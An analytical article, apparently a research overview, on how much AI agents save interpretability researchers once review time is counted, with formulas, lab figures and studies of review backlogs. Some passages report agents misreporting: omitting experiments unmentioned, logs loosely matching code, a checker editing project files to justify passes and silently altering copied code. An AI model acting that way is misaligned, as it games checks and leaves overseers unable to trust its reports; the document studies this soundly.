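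In 2026, a hobbyist working without a team used Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether software could break down a soft prompt (a string of numbers that steers a model the way written instructions would) into a weighted mixture of ordinary written prompts. Claude worked for about 36 hours, mostly on inefficient training runs, and the hobbyist was present for only a couple of those hours.

The hobbyist then tried to write up the results but couldn't trust them. Most of the work they checked had no obvious mistakes, but the agent had left out some obvious follow-up experiments without reporting it, and parts of its research log were only loosely related to the code. The hobbyist wasn't expert enough in every part of the project to be sure of catching the errors, and gave up.

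By the definition used here there was no speedup, because no result passed the check, even though the project took only two hours of human attention and might have taken weeks by hand. The hobbyist attributed this partly to their own lack of expertise and left open whether a better-qualified person could have succeeded, which seems the right conclusion from one case. The case does suggest that agents save less time for people who are new to an area, who may also be the most tempted to rely on them.

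The toolkit *Seer* addresses a different problem, the time spent on setup. It prepares a remote computer with the model, data and necessary software, then lets an agent work in a notebook that the researcher can watch. In one example, the agent investigates a model that other researchers had trained to secretly assume its user is female. In another, it repeats an Anthropic experiment on a Google model, Gemma 3 27B.

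A typical run takes 10 to 60 minutes on a processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour, so it uses at most about $2 of processor time. The toolkit's makers give no figure for the setup time it saves researchers, although saving that time is its main purpose.

Arya Jakkli and four other contributors applied for a grant on Manifund, a website for funding projects, to support Seer, which aims to make research with agents "faster and less painful". They cite interest from other programmers as evidence of demand. They also say Seer might fail because researchers stay with Claude Code and their own notebooks, which is a reasonable worry if the setup it replaces takes only a few minutes.

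### What the laboratories say about their own research

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such evidence. Both companies sell the agents they are reporting on, but only they can see the internal records.

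In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other work records, and found no area of its work at the highest level.

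The 26% figure describes who does the work but not how long supervision takes. Supervising a task that Claude leads might take five minutes or half a day. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic's experience with code suggests that the human part of the work can grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

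OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) comes closer to measuring human effort. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But a one-minute correction and two hours of help both count as one intervention, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success, and included only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Interpretability tasks were probably more likely to be excluded, because they often lack a clear right answer.

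According to the same report, researchers posted fewer questions in a main support channel, and fewer of them came to the office hours where other teams helped with faulty experiments. One team stopped holding these sessions. The drop in questions presumably saved some time for the colleagues who used to answer them, but OpenAI counted posts and did not measure the time saved.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded without help more often in October than in March. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI says part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

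OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the median answer as 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents produce at least as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the estimate comes from a hypothetical choice about a team, not from timed work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier evidence that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

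But some of the same researchers said agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

### Is any of this about interpretability?

The accounts that are about interpretability have almost no numbers, and the ones with numbers are about AI research in general.

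| Speaker | What they sell or study | Main claim | Number given for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Sells interpretability | Human checking limits how many experiments agents can usefully run | None |
| Chenhao Tan | Studies automatic checking | Trusting agents is harder than running them | None |
| A hobbyist | Spare-time project | The output was too hard to verify | Present for about 2 of 36 hours |
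| *Seer* | Free toolkit, seeking a grant | Less time lost to setup | Length and price of a run only |
| Anthropic | Sells Claude | Claude leads part of its research | 26% of the work |
| OpenAI | Sells GPT models and Codex | Agents complete more tasks unaided | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |

None of the laboratories' figures here covers interpretability separately. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* treats research as a single department, in which median use of agents was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. OpenAI's November report separates out Safety and Alignment, the nearest category, but reports only that people's documented working weeks there rose by 77% between January and September. New hires and transfers from other areas account for the rise, so the figure doesn't measure time saved. Researchers in safety monitoring, another neighbouring field, told OpenAI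 that people had come up with every idea they named for its two latest models.

Anthropic's closest figure is for computing. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. The higher share may not mean that safety researchers rely on agents more than their colleagues do. Anthropic warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, and interpretability on a small model needs very little computing.

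The general averages are also a poor guide to interpretability research, because OpenAI's results vary widely by task. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 29% when building environments for training and evaluating models. An interpretability researcher might do much better than average if she mostly asks an agent why her code crashed, but much worse if she asks it to design a new test of what a feature does.

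Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, and they recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time. If a laboratory recorded those hours separately for its interpretability team, including time spent reviewing agents' work, it could start to work out how much time agents save that team, which its current figures don't show.

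## How long does it take people to check the output?

The speedups calculated earlier for grouped graphs and circuit components rest on assumed checking times. Only the team behind Tan's automatic checker, MechEvalAgent, appears to have published measured times for interpretability research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested the checker by having people review 30 pieces of research using the same checklist as the software. The reviewers took 2.2 hours per piece on average.

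### What the reviewers did

Ten of the 30 pieces were replications, in which an agent received a goal and a hypothesis from published work and had to test the hypothesis. One of these replicated work on the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. Another ten were open-ended studies, in which an agent received a question with no known answer, such as how a model recognises sarcasm or why it struggles to write a set number of words. The last ten were published projects by human researchers, with their code.

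Each agent's output was a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report. The reviewer worked through just over twenty yes-or-no items. Some need only careful reading, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the main results have error bars. Others require running the code, and the new results must be within 5% of the originals. The last few are about whether the finding holds on new examples or in another model.

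| Kind of research | Average time for a person | Typical time for MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Replication by an agent | 1.0 hour | Under 30 minutes |
| Open-ended study by an agent | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes |
| Project by human researchers | 3.35 hours | About an hour |

The gap between the first two rows is probably the most useful result for estimating the review burden. Agents produced replications and open-ended studies in the same format, but the open-ended studies took more than twice as long to check. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to understand the hypothesis and method the agent had chosen. With a replication, the reviewer could also compare the result with a published answer. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research partnerships between people and AI, says that nobody can predict checking time from the length of an output, because a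 short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Checking time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows, and what is at stake.

These times have some weaknesses. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, so they already knew the checklist well. Each output had only one reviewer, so differences between kinds of research could partly be differences between reviewers. The paper gives averages but not the spread, which could be wide with only ten outputs of each kind.

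The reviewers' task also differed from what a researcher would normally do with an agent's results. She would rarely rerun everything and then try the finding on a second model, so her check might be shorter. But she would have to decide whether the finding is new or worth pursuing, which the checklist doesn't cover. The 2.2 hours exclude rework, because the reviewers only recorded faults.

### What the reviewers found, and what they missed

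The reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the same failures, missed the other 20, and reported 51 that the reviewers hadn't.

Some of the 51 are real faults that a person could easily overlook. In a replication about acronyms, the agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. The human reviewer found nothing wrong with that project. In another case, a reviewer criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code switched models only after a loading error.

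The reviewers also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, a report on how models process instructions in several languages gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 for the whole task, although the figure came from translation alone.

Others among the 51 are probably disagreements about the checklist. MechEvalAgent counted code as redundant when an agent had copied a block to run it on different inputs, but the reviewers accepted such copies. MechEvalAgent and the reviewers agreed on that item only 30% to 40% of the time.

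If all 51 failures that only MechEvalAgent reported were genuine, the reviewers found 87 of at least 138 failures, or 63%. Capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many failures both missed. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the failures that the reviewers found. If it found the same share of all failures, its 118 reports imply a total of about 153, so both missed about 15. The true total is probably higher, because obvious failures are easy for both to find, though it would be lower if many of the 51 weren't failures. In any case, an expert who spends hours on a careful check still misses a good part of what is wrong.

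A second person might have raised quite different points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another raised, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%. Reviewers with a fixed checklist should agree more than that, but when MechEvalAgent disagrees with a single reviewer, it isn't clear which of them is wrong.

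### Who checks the checker?

MechEvalAgent takes almost no human time to run, so it would remove most of the reviewing work if researchers could rely on it. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of the checklist verdicts. Two versions that couldn't run code agreed on only about 45%, mostly because they marked too many items as failed. This is good evidence that a checker has to run the code, not just read the report.

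The 80% agreement is weak evidence of MechEvalAgent's usefulness because most items pass. The human reviewers found about three failures per output on a list of about twenty items. If each failure was one item, a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them roughly 85% of the time. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures the reviewers found, which is a better measure of its usefulness. The reviewers also rated its verdicts above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own team's system and could see its reasoning.

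In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy code and rerun it exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or silently changed the copy. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and monitored changes, and they report that stricter instructions nearly solved the problem. They also found that it tended to avoid negative feedback and pass ambiguous items, so they ran it three times on each output and passed an item only if all three runs did.

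MechEvalAgent tests whether results are reproducible by having the same model repeat the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report. This can reveal that a report doesn't match its code, as it did with the acronyms, but it is less likely to catch mistakes the model tends to repeat.

The comparison with human reviewers partly addresses Tan's worry that his team didn't know how to judge its own checker. But a researcher who runs MechEvalAgent on a new project has no human verdicts to compare it with.

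She could check only the failures that MechEvalAgent reports, which averaged about four per output. In the study of journal reviews, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, checking four failures would take her just under 40 minutes, compared with 2.2 hours for a full review. This estimate is rough because the scientists were judging criticisms of work in other fields. She would also miss the failures that MechEvalAgent did not find, which were nearly a quarter of those that people found.

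An AI checker can also check less carefully when it is told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted a wrong figure in 30% of a set of short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check them. When told the true error rate, the checker looked up practically every figure and missed no errors. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the remaining errors were all ones it could have caught by looking up more lines.

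Warning the checker didn't help. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. The test covers one model and one kind of document, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't tell a checking agent that the work is usually reliable.

### When checking costs more than it saves

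The break-even rule for grouped graphs applies to any output that people review. Let *H* be the hours that a task takes by hand, *R* the hours that a researcher needs to review the AI's result, and *f* the share of results that she has to redo by hand. (In the estimates for agents, *f* stood for checking time as a fraction of time by hand.) AI saves time if reviewing every result and redoing the failures takes less than *H*:

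*R* + *fH* < *H*, which means *R* < *H*(1 − *f*)

If a task takes 1.5 hours by hand and one AI result in five has to be redone, the review must take less than 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 hours to save time. Both inputs are illustrative. The 1.5 hours is the middle of the usual estimate for reading an attribution graph, and the one-in-five rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often researchers have to redo an automatic grouping. The limit would be lower if the rule included the time spent briefing and supervising the AI.

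The table gives the speedup for the same 1.5-hour task.

| Review time | No results redone | One in five redone | Half redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 hours | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

An agent can save time on a long task even if its output takes hours to review. If half of the open-ended agent studies had to be redone, using an agent would still save time on any study that takes a person more than 4.6 hours, even with the 2.3-hour review. If four in five had to be redone, the study would need to take a person more than 11.5 hours. Finding out how a model recognises sarcasm surely takes longer than that, so an agent could save time on investigations even if most of its attempts failed. On a task that takes 1.5 hours by hand, the same review would take longer than the task itself. This comparison somewhat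 favours investigations, because longer ones probably also take longer to review.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, applies the same reasoning. An expert tries the model, reviews its output, and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. Lijo reports that tasks took an average of 404 minutes by hand, compared with 109 minutes to review GPT-5's output and about 4.5 minutes to run the model. The experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human version 39% of the time. If they have to redo the other 61% from scratch, the speedup is 1.12x.

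Lijo points out that the time needed to fix a failed draft is an assumption. If fixing took no time, the speedup would be 3.56, so the data are consistent with any speedup between the two estimates. Even a perfect model that worked instantly could not give a speedup above 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7, unless review became faster. The review time is how long graders took to compare deliverables, so someone reviewing work for her own use might be faster or slower.

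The assumption about rework matters in interpretability too. A researcher can correct a misplaced feature in a supernode in a minute, in which case *fH* greatly overstates the rework time. If an agent has explained the wrong mechanism, she may have to start again and may also have lost time by taking its explanation seriously.

### Errors that get past the review

The rule assumes that the review catches every error, which the MechEvalAgent comparison shows to be unrealistic. Lijo suggests calculating how much time a missed error can waste before the tool stops being worthwhile. For example, the 1.5-hour task takes half an hour to review, and the AI's result is wrong one time in five. If the review catches three of every four wrong results, the researcher spends 0.5 hours reviewing and an average of 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 hours redoing work, which saves her 0.775 hours (about 47 minutes) per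 task. But 5% of her results are wrong without her knowing it. If a missed error takes up more than 0.775 / 0.05 = 15.5 hours of her time later, she would have done better to work by hand, assuming that she makes no mistakes of her own.

Fifteen hours is a long time for a graph that she reads once, but not for a result that other experiments build on.

Better AI models will reduce the need for checking, though perhaps slowly. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, the chance of finding an error rises steeply at first and then levels off. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, someone who checks for the ideal length of time saves only about 2.3 times the average time it takes to find an error, which is less than 12 minutes if that average is five minutes. Just as many errors get through, because the checker spends less time checking as the AI improves, until the AI is so reliable that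 checking is no longer worth the time. These results follow from the mathematical model's assumptions, and when Lijo tested AI reviewers, most of them checked either everything or nothing.

A researcher has to check many results before she can safely stop checking. If she checks *n* results and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that an agent's replications are wrong less than 1% of the time, she would therefore have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. Reviewers needed an hour for each replication, so this would take about 300 hours, and she might have to repeat it when the model changes.

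### Sampling labels and correcting them

Feature labels are short and numerous, so a researcher can check a sample of them to estimate how many are wrong. The size of the sample hardly depends on how many labels there are. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, she needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

labels. For the 38% of labels that failed the manual check described earlier, and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 0.0025, or about 362 labels. At an assumed three minutes each, she would need about 18 hours, whether the set had twenty thousand labels or a million. She could settle for a margin of ten points and finish in less than five hours. A margin of two points would take 113 hours, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

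The sample has to be random, unlike the 50 labels used to calculate the 38%. A separate estimate for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would require 26 samples, or about 470 hours.

She knows roughly how many labels are bad from the estimate, but not which ones. To find them, she has to check every label, and both checking and correcting take longer as the set grows. The table assumes three minutes to check a label and, as before, five minutes to write one.

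| Labels in the set | Estimating the failure rate | Checking every label | Labels that fail, at 38% | Rewriting those labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 hours | 50 hours | 380 | 32 hours |
| 16,384 | 18 hours | 819 hours | 6,226 | 519 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 18 hours | 50,000 hours | 380,000 | 32,000 hours |

Checking a million labels and rewriting the ones that fail would take about 82,000 hours, almost exactly as long as writing them all by hand. If a label takes five minutes to write and 38% fail, checking saves time only when it takes less than 3.1 minutes per label, and the assumed check takes three. At these assumed rates, automatic labels save almost no human time if people check all of them.

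A researcher needs to check only the labels she relies on, however many the software has written. For a graph with 80 features, this takes four hours at three minutes per label, and she can expect to rewrite about 30 of them. The 18-hour sample is still useful for choosing between two labelling methods, or for finding out whether a new SAE's labels are good enough to search.

### Two agent papers that their reviewers rejected

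Reviewing a whole research paper can take days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

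Both questions involved working with a model's internals, though neither was strictly about interpretability. One was whether changes to a model's weights could separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to use the internals of a model that makes predictions from tables of data to trigger an alarm when the model's accuracy drops on new data.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues don't give the hours spent on each review, but they say they could study only two papers because this kind of grading requires experts to spend "days on the review". That is presumably much longer than the 2.3 hours Bai and colleagues measured for open-ended studies, although "days" might include time spent on other things. The tasks also differ, because a checklist reviewer decides whether the code runs and the claims match the results, while the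 authors had to decide whether the work was sound, original and worth publishing.

These reviewers had spent months on the questions, so they knew more about them than almost anyone else. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper about the alarm, recognised that the agent's proposed method was either identical to one earlier method or part of another. He also knew from experience that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work. Another reviewer would have had to search the literature to learn the first point and perhaps run experiments to learn the second.

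The agents' writing made the reviews harder. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", and David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, described its prose as dense and heavily hedged. Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to rewrite their drafts to be more accessible. Clearer reports might therefore be one of the easier ways to cut review time.

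Under the break-even rule, reviewing saves no time if every result fails, however quick the review is. Two failures out of two are too few to show that every result would fail, and the true failure rate could be as low as about 16%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But they gave detailed reasons, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent's paper had many of the same weaknesses. The team plans to test newer models.

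The failure rate also depends on what the researcher wants from the agent. These agents did all the engineering with little help, both authors were impressed by their literature reviews, and Africa found one of the minor results significant. A researcher who had asked only for a literature review and working experiments might have kept most of the output.

AI reviewers could have saved the authors some reading. The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults the authors later named. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and it mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers the authors rejected outright. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have accepted a good one. Even a reliable filter would save only the time spent reviewing bad papers, and the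 researcher would still have to do the failed projects herself.

Finding out why an agent failed takes even longer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that analysing the agents' logs took over a hundred hours. A researcher who only wants to know whether she can use a paper doesn't need to do this. But if she wants to rescue the project by building on the agent's experiments, she will have to analyse at least some of the logs, because they record which ideas the agent dropped after a single weak test.

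## What slows research down once one stage is automated?

When AI takes over part of a project, people still have to choose the question, review the work, test the answer and work out what it means. The time this takes limits how much faster the whole project can go, however fast the automated part becomes.

### The limit on overall speedup

In the earlier example, a researcher spent 1.5 hours annotating an attribution graph. Suppose the whole study of that graph takes her six hours. If AI did the annotation instantly and perfectly, the study would still take 4.5 hours, a speedup of 6 ÷ 4.5 = 1.33 times. If she spent half an hour checking the annotation, the study would take five hours, and the speedup would fall to 1.2 times.

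Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. With a term for review, the law is

speedup = *T* ÷ (*T* − *s* + *s*/*k* + *R*)

where *T* is the hours the whole project takes by hand, *s* is the hours spent on the automated stage, *k* is how many times faster AI does that stage, and *R* is the hours of review that it adds. With *k* = 10 and half an hour of review, the speedup is 1.17. An infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 1.2, whereas cutting the review to 15 minutes would raise it to 1.22.

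The table extends the example by splitting the other 4.5 hours into 2.5 hours of testing and 2 hours of other work. Each automated stage takes AI no time but adds half an hour of review.

| Automated stages | Hours left, with review | Speedup | Speedup without any review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 5 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Annotation and testing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Everything | 1.5 | 4 | No limit |

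Automating annotation alone looks disappointing, but it makes automating testing more valuable later. Once AI does everything except the human review, the speedup depends entirely on how long that review takes.

### From code written to software released

Software is a good place to test this limit because GitHub, where programmers store and share code, records most stages of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers who began using AI tools. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have used AI without leaving a trace.

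Commits, the batches of changes that developers save, rose by 180% among people using autocomplete, agents that they supervised and agents that worked alone. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that others can install, rose by 30%. The figures for commits and releases are not quite comparable, because the releases figure leaves out the agents that worked alone. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

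| Stage | Rise with autocomplete | Rise with supervised agents | Prediction for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 55% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

The predictions come from a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much, the next produces

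(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Even an infinite supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%, and by the last stage it would raise releases by about 9%. The model's general limit has Amdahl's law as a special case. Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit these figures, so the close match is weak evidence that the model is right.

Supervised agents did better than the same equation predicts, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The limit therefore rises as AI takes on more stages.

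The study measures output at each stage, not the hours people spent there, so the human bottleneck is an inference. Other explanations are possible for at least some stages. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the line count, and developers who write more code may have no reason to publish more often.

Released software may go unused. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Either the extra apps were worse or people had no time to discover them. Researchers could similarly produce more findings than their colleagues have time to read.

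### How the slow stage has moved in interpretability

Interpretability has no comparable records, so the evidence about its slow stages comes mostly from what researchers say and what they choose to automate.

When Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit in 2022, they had to both find the important heads and explain them. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, a program that automates much of the search. It treats the model as a network of connections, disrupts them, and removes those that have little effect on the answer. Two later methods, EAP and EAP-IG, score each connection by its estimated importance, which makes larger models easier to search. According to Khan and colleagues, explaining what these methods find still largely requires human analysis.

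By 2026 researchers could treat locating a circuit's components as a solved first step. Haklay and colleagues give their agent a finished list of components, citing progress in finding circuits. Khan and colleagues found several benchmarks for locating circuits but none for explaining the circuits' components, so they built one.

This shows that locating circuits became routine, but not that it used to take most of the time. Haklay and colleagues say that analysing a circuit typically took several researchers and substantial time, but they don't break that time down by stage. Wang and colleagues had to invent a new test for almost every guess about what a head did, so explanation may already have been the bottleneck before ACDC made that obvious.

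The bottleneck next shifts from explaining to validating. This is clearest in feature labeling, where scoring labels takes far more computation than writing them. Human hours may be split differently between the two tasks.

For circuits, HyVE's failures came mostly when it tested its guesses, and Haklay and colleagues call manual evaluation a "substantial scalability bottleneck". Poor testing by an agent leads to mistakes, while manual evaluation takes time because a person has to decide whether to trust the agent. Only Bai and colleagues measured that time, finding an average review of 2.2 hours, and they didn't measure how long the same projects would have taken by hand. The claim that validation is now the slow stage fits what Goodfire and Tan report, but nobody has measured the change.

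### When outputs arrive faster than anyone can read them

Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher does the same project as before. But she may run more projects because each one takes less time, and projects then pile up at the slow stage.

Suppose a researcher reviews for six hours a day and each output takes 2.2 hours, so she clears about 2.7 outputs a day. If her agents produce ten a day, about seven go unreviewed, and after twenty working days the backlog is about 145 outputs, or 53 days of review. If the agents worked twice as fast, the backlog would grow faster, but she would still clear only 2.7 a day. To keep up with ten a day, she would need about 3.7 reviewers working at her pace, or a way to review each output in 36 minutes.

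She would face delays even if her agents produced slightly less than she could review. Suppose outputs arrive at random and their review times vary widely, as in the simplest mathematical model of a queue. If 2.5 outputs arrive a day, she finishes reviewing each one an average of 4.4 days after it arrives. At two a day, the average falls to 1.4 days. She can therefore review outputs promptly only if she leaves some of her reviewing time unused.

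Colleagues may not be able to help much with reviewing a researcher's work, because they already have plenty to read. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

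The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

AI probably caused only part of the rise. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain in output at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

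The evidence on review is clearer. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle as before.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed roughly tripled too, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers' capacity for careful review apparently stayed about the same, and they handled most of the extra work by approving pull requests without comment.

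Careful review also became slower. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume rose, 114 hours at the peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers.

Not every study seems to find delays. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from every agent it examined merged faster on average than human ones. This may be because agents receive easier tasks, whereas He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Some pull requests may also merge quickly because nobody reviews them. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no comment or review from anyone else.

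The company's merge rate and the share of changes that developers later reversed both stayed about the same. Lighter review therefore did no obvious damage, though these measures would miss subtle bugs and code that is hard to maintain.

Researchers will probably face the same limit on careful reading, but they are less likely to notice errors when they skip it, because a wrong explanation of a circuit doesn't cause crashes or customer complaints. A researcher is also often the only reviewer of her own agents' work, so she can't share the reviewing with others as the company did.

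Most organisations would probably gain no more output than the company did, because it set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Using AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Interpretability code is often small and new, so gains in the coding part of the research might be closer to 44%.

### Four ways to deal with the backlog

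A researcher who gets ten outputs a day but has time to check fewer than three can filter them, read a random sample, have AI review them, or run fewer experiments.

**Filtering** means that a model rates the outputs and the researcher reads the best, as Patel and colleagues did with their 1,000 graphs. This is risky because bugs often produce striking results. Suppose one output in ten contains a real discovery and another one in ten contains a bug that looks like a discovery. A filter that favours striking results would put both kinds at the top, so half of the apparent discoveries the researcher reads would be false.

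Checking only a sample of the outputs leaves most errors uncorrected, as it does with feature labels. If a researcher reads a random 27% of the outputs, any particular wrong result has a 73% chance of going unread.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an untested scheme for sampling AI-assisted work and checking that people understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, they would have to pause development of that work, and of any release that depends on it, until they understood it.

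Bodkin and colleagues expect only modest overhead. That may be true of the audits themselves, but to be confident of passing, a researcher would have to understand everything she might be asked about, so in the queue example she would have to accept fewer outputs. The scheme would also need changes for interpretability, where the result is an explanation of a model's internals, because it doesn't expect people to explain those internals beyond what the industry generally understands.

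**AI review** could reduce her work the most. If MechEvalAgent lists the faults and she checks only those, at roughly 40 minutes per output as calculated earlier, she clears nine outputs a day, which is almost enough. She can't expect it to find many outputs faultless, because more than 90% of the projects in its trial had at least one reproducibility failure. It also misses some faults. The software company's experience suggests that automated review may also gradually replace human reading, even if managers introduce it as an addition.

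**Running fewer experiments** prevents a backlog. A researcher loses little if nobody would have read the extra outputs anyway, but she has to choose the experiments before seeing any results, and may pass over one that would have surprised her. She may also favour whatever is quickest to check. At the review times Bai and colleagues measured, she could check six replications a day but only two or three open-ended studies, which gives her a reason to prefer questions that somebody has already answered.

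## Do controlled trials find that AI speeds up experts?

The software studies by Demirer, He and their colleagues didn't randomly assign who used AI, so some of the gains they measured may be due to differences between early adopters and other developers. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which tasks or people may use AI. There seems to be no such trial of interpretability researchers. The nearest evidence is about programmers, and in the best-known trial, experts working on their own projects were slower with AI.

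### Sixteen developers in their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a METR study of 16 developers working on software they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

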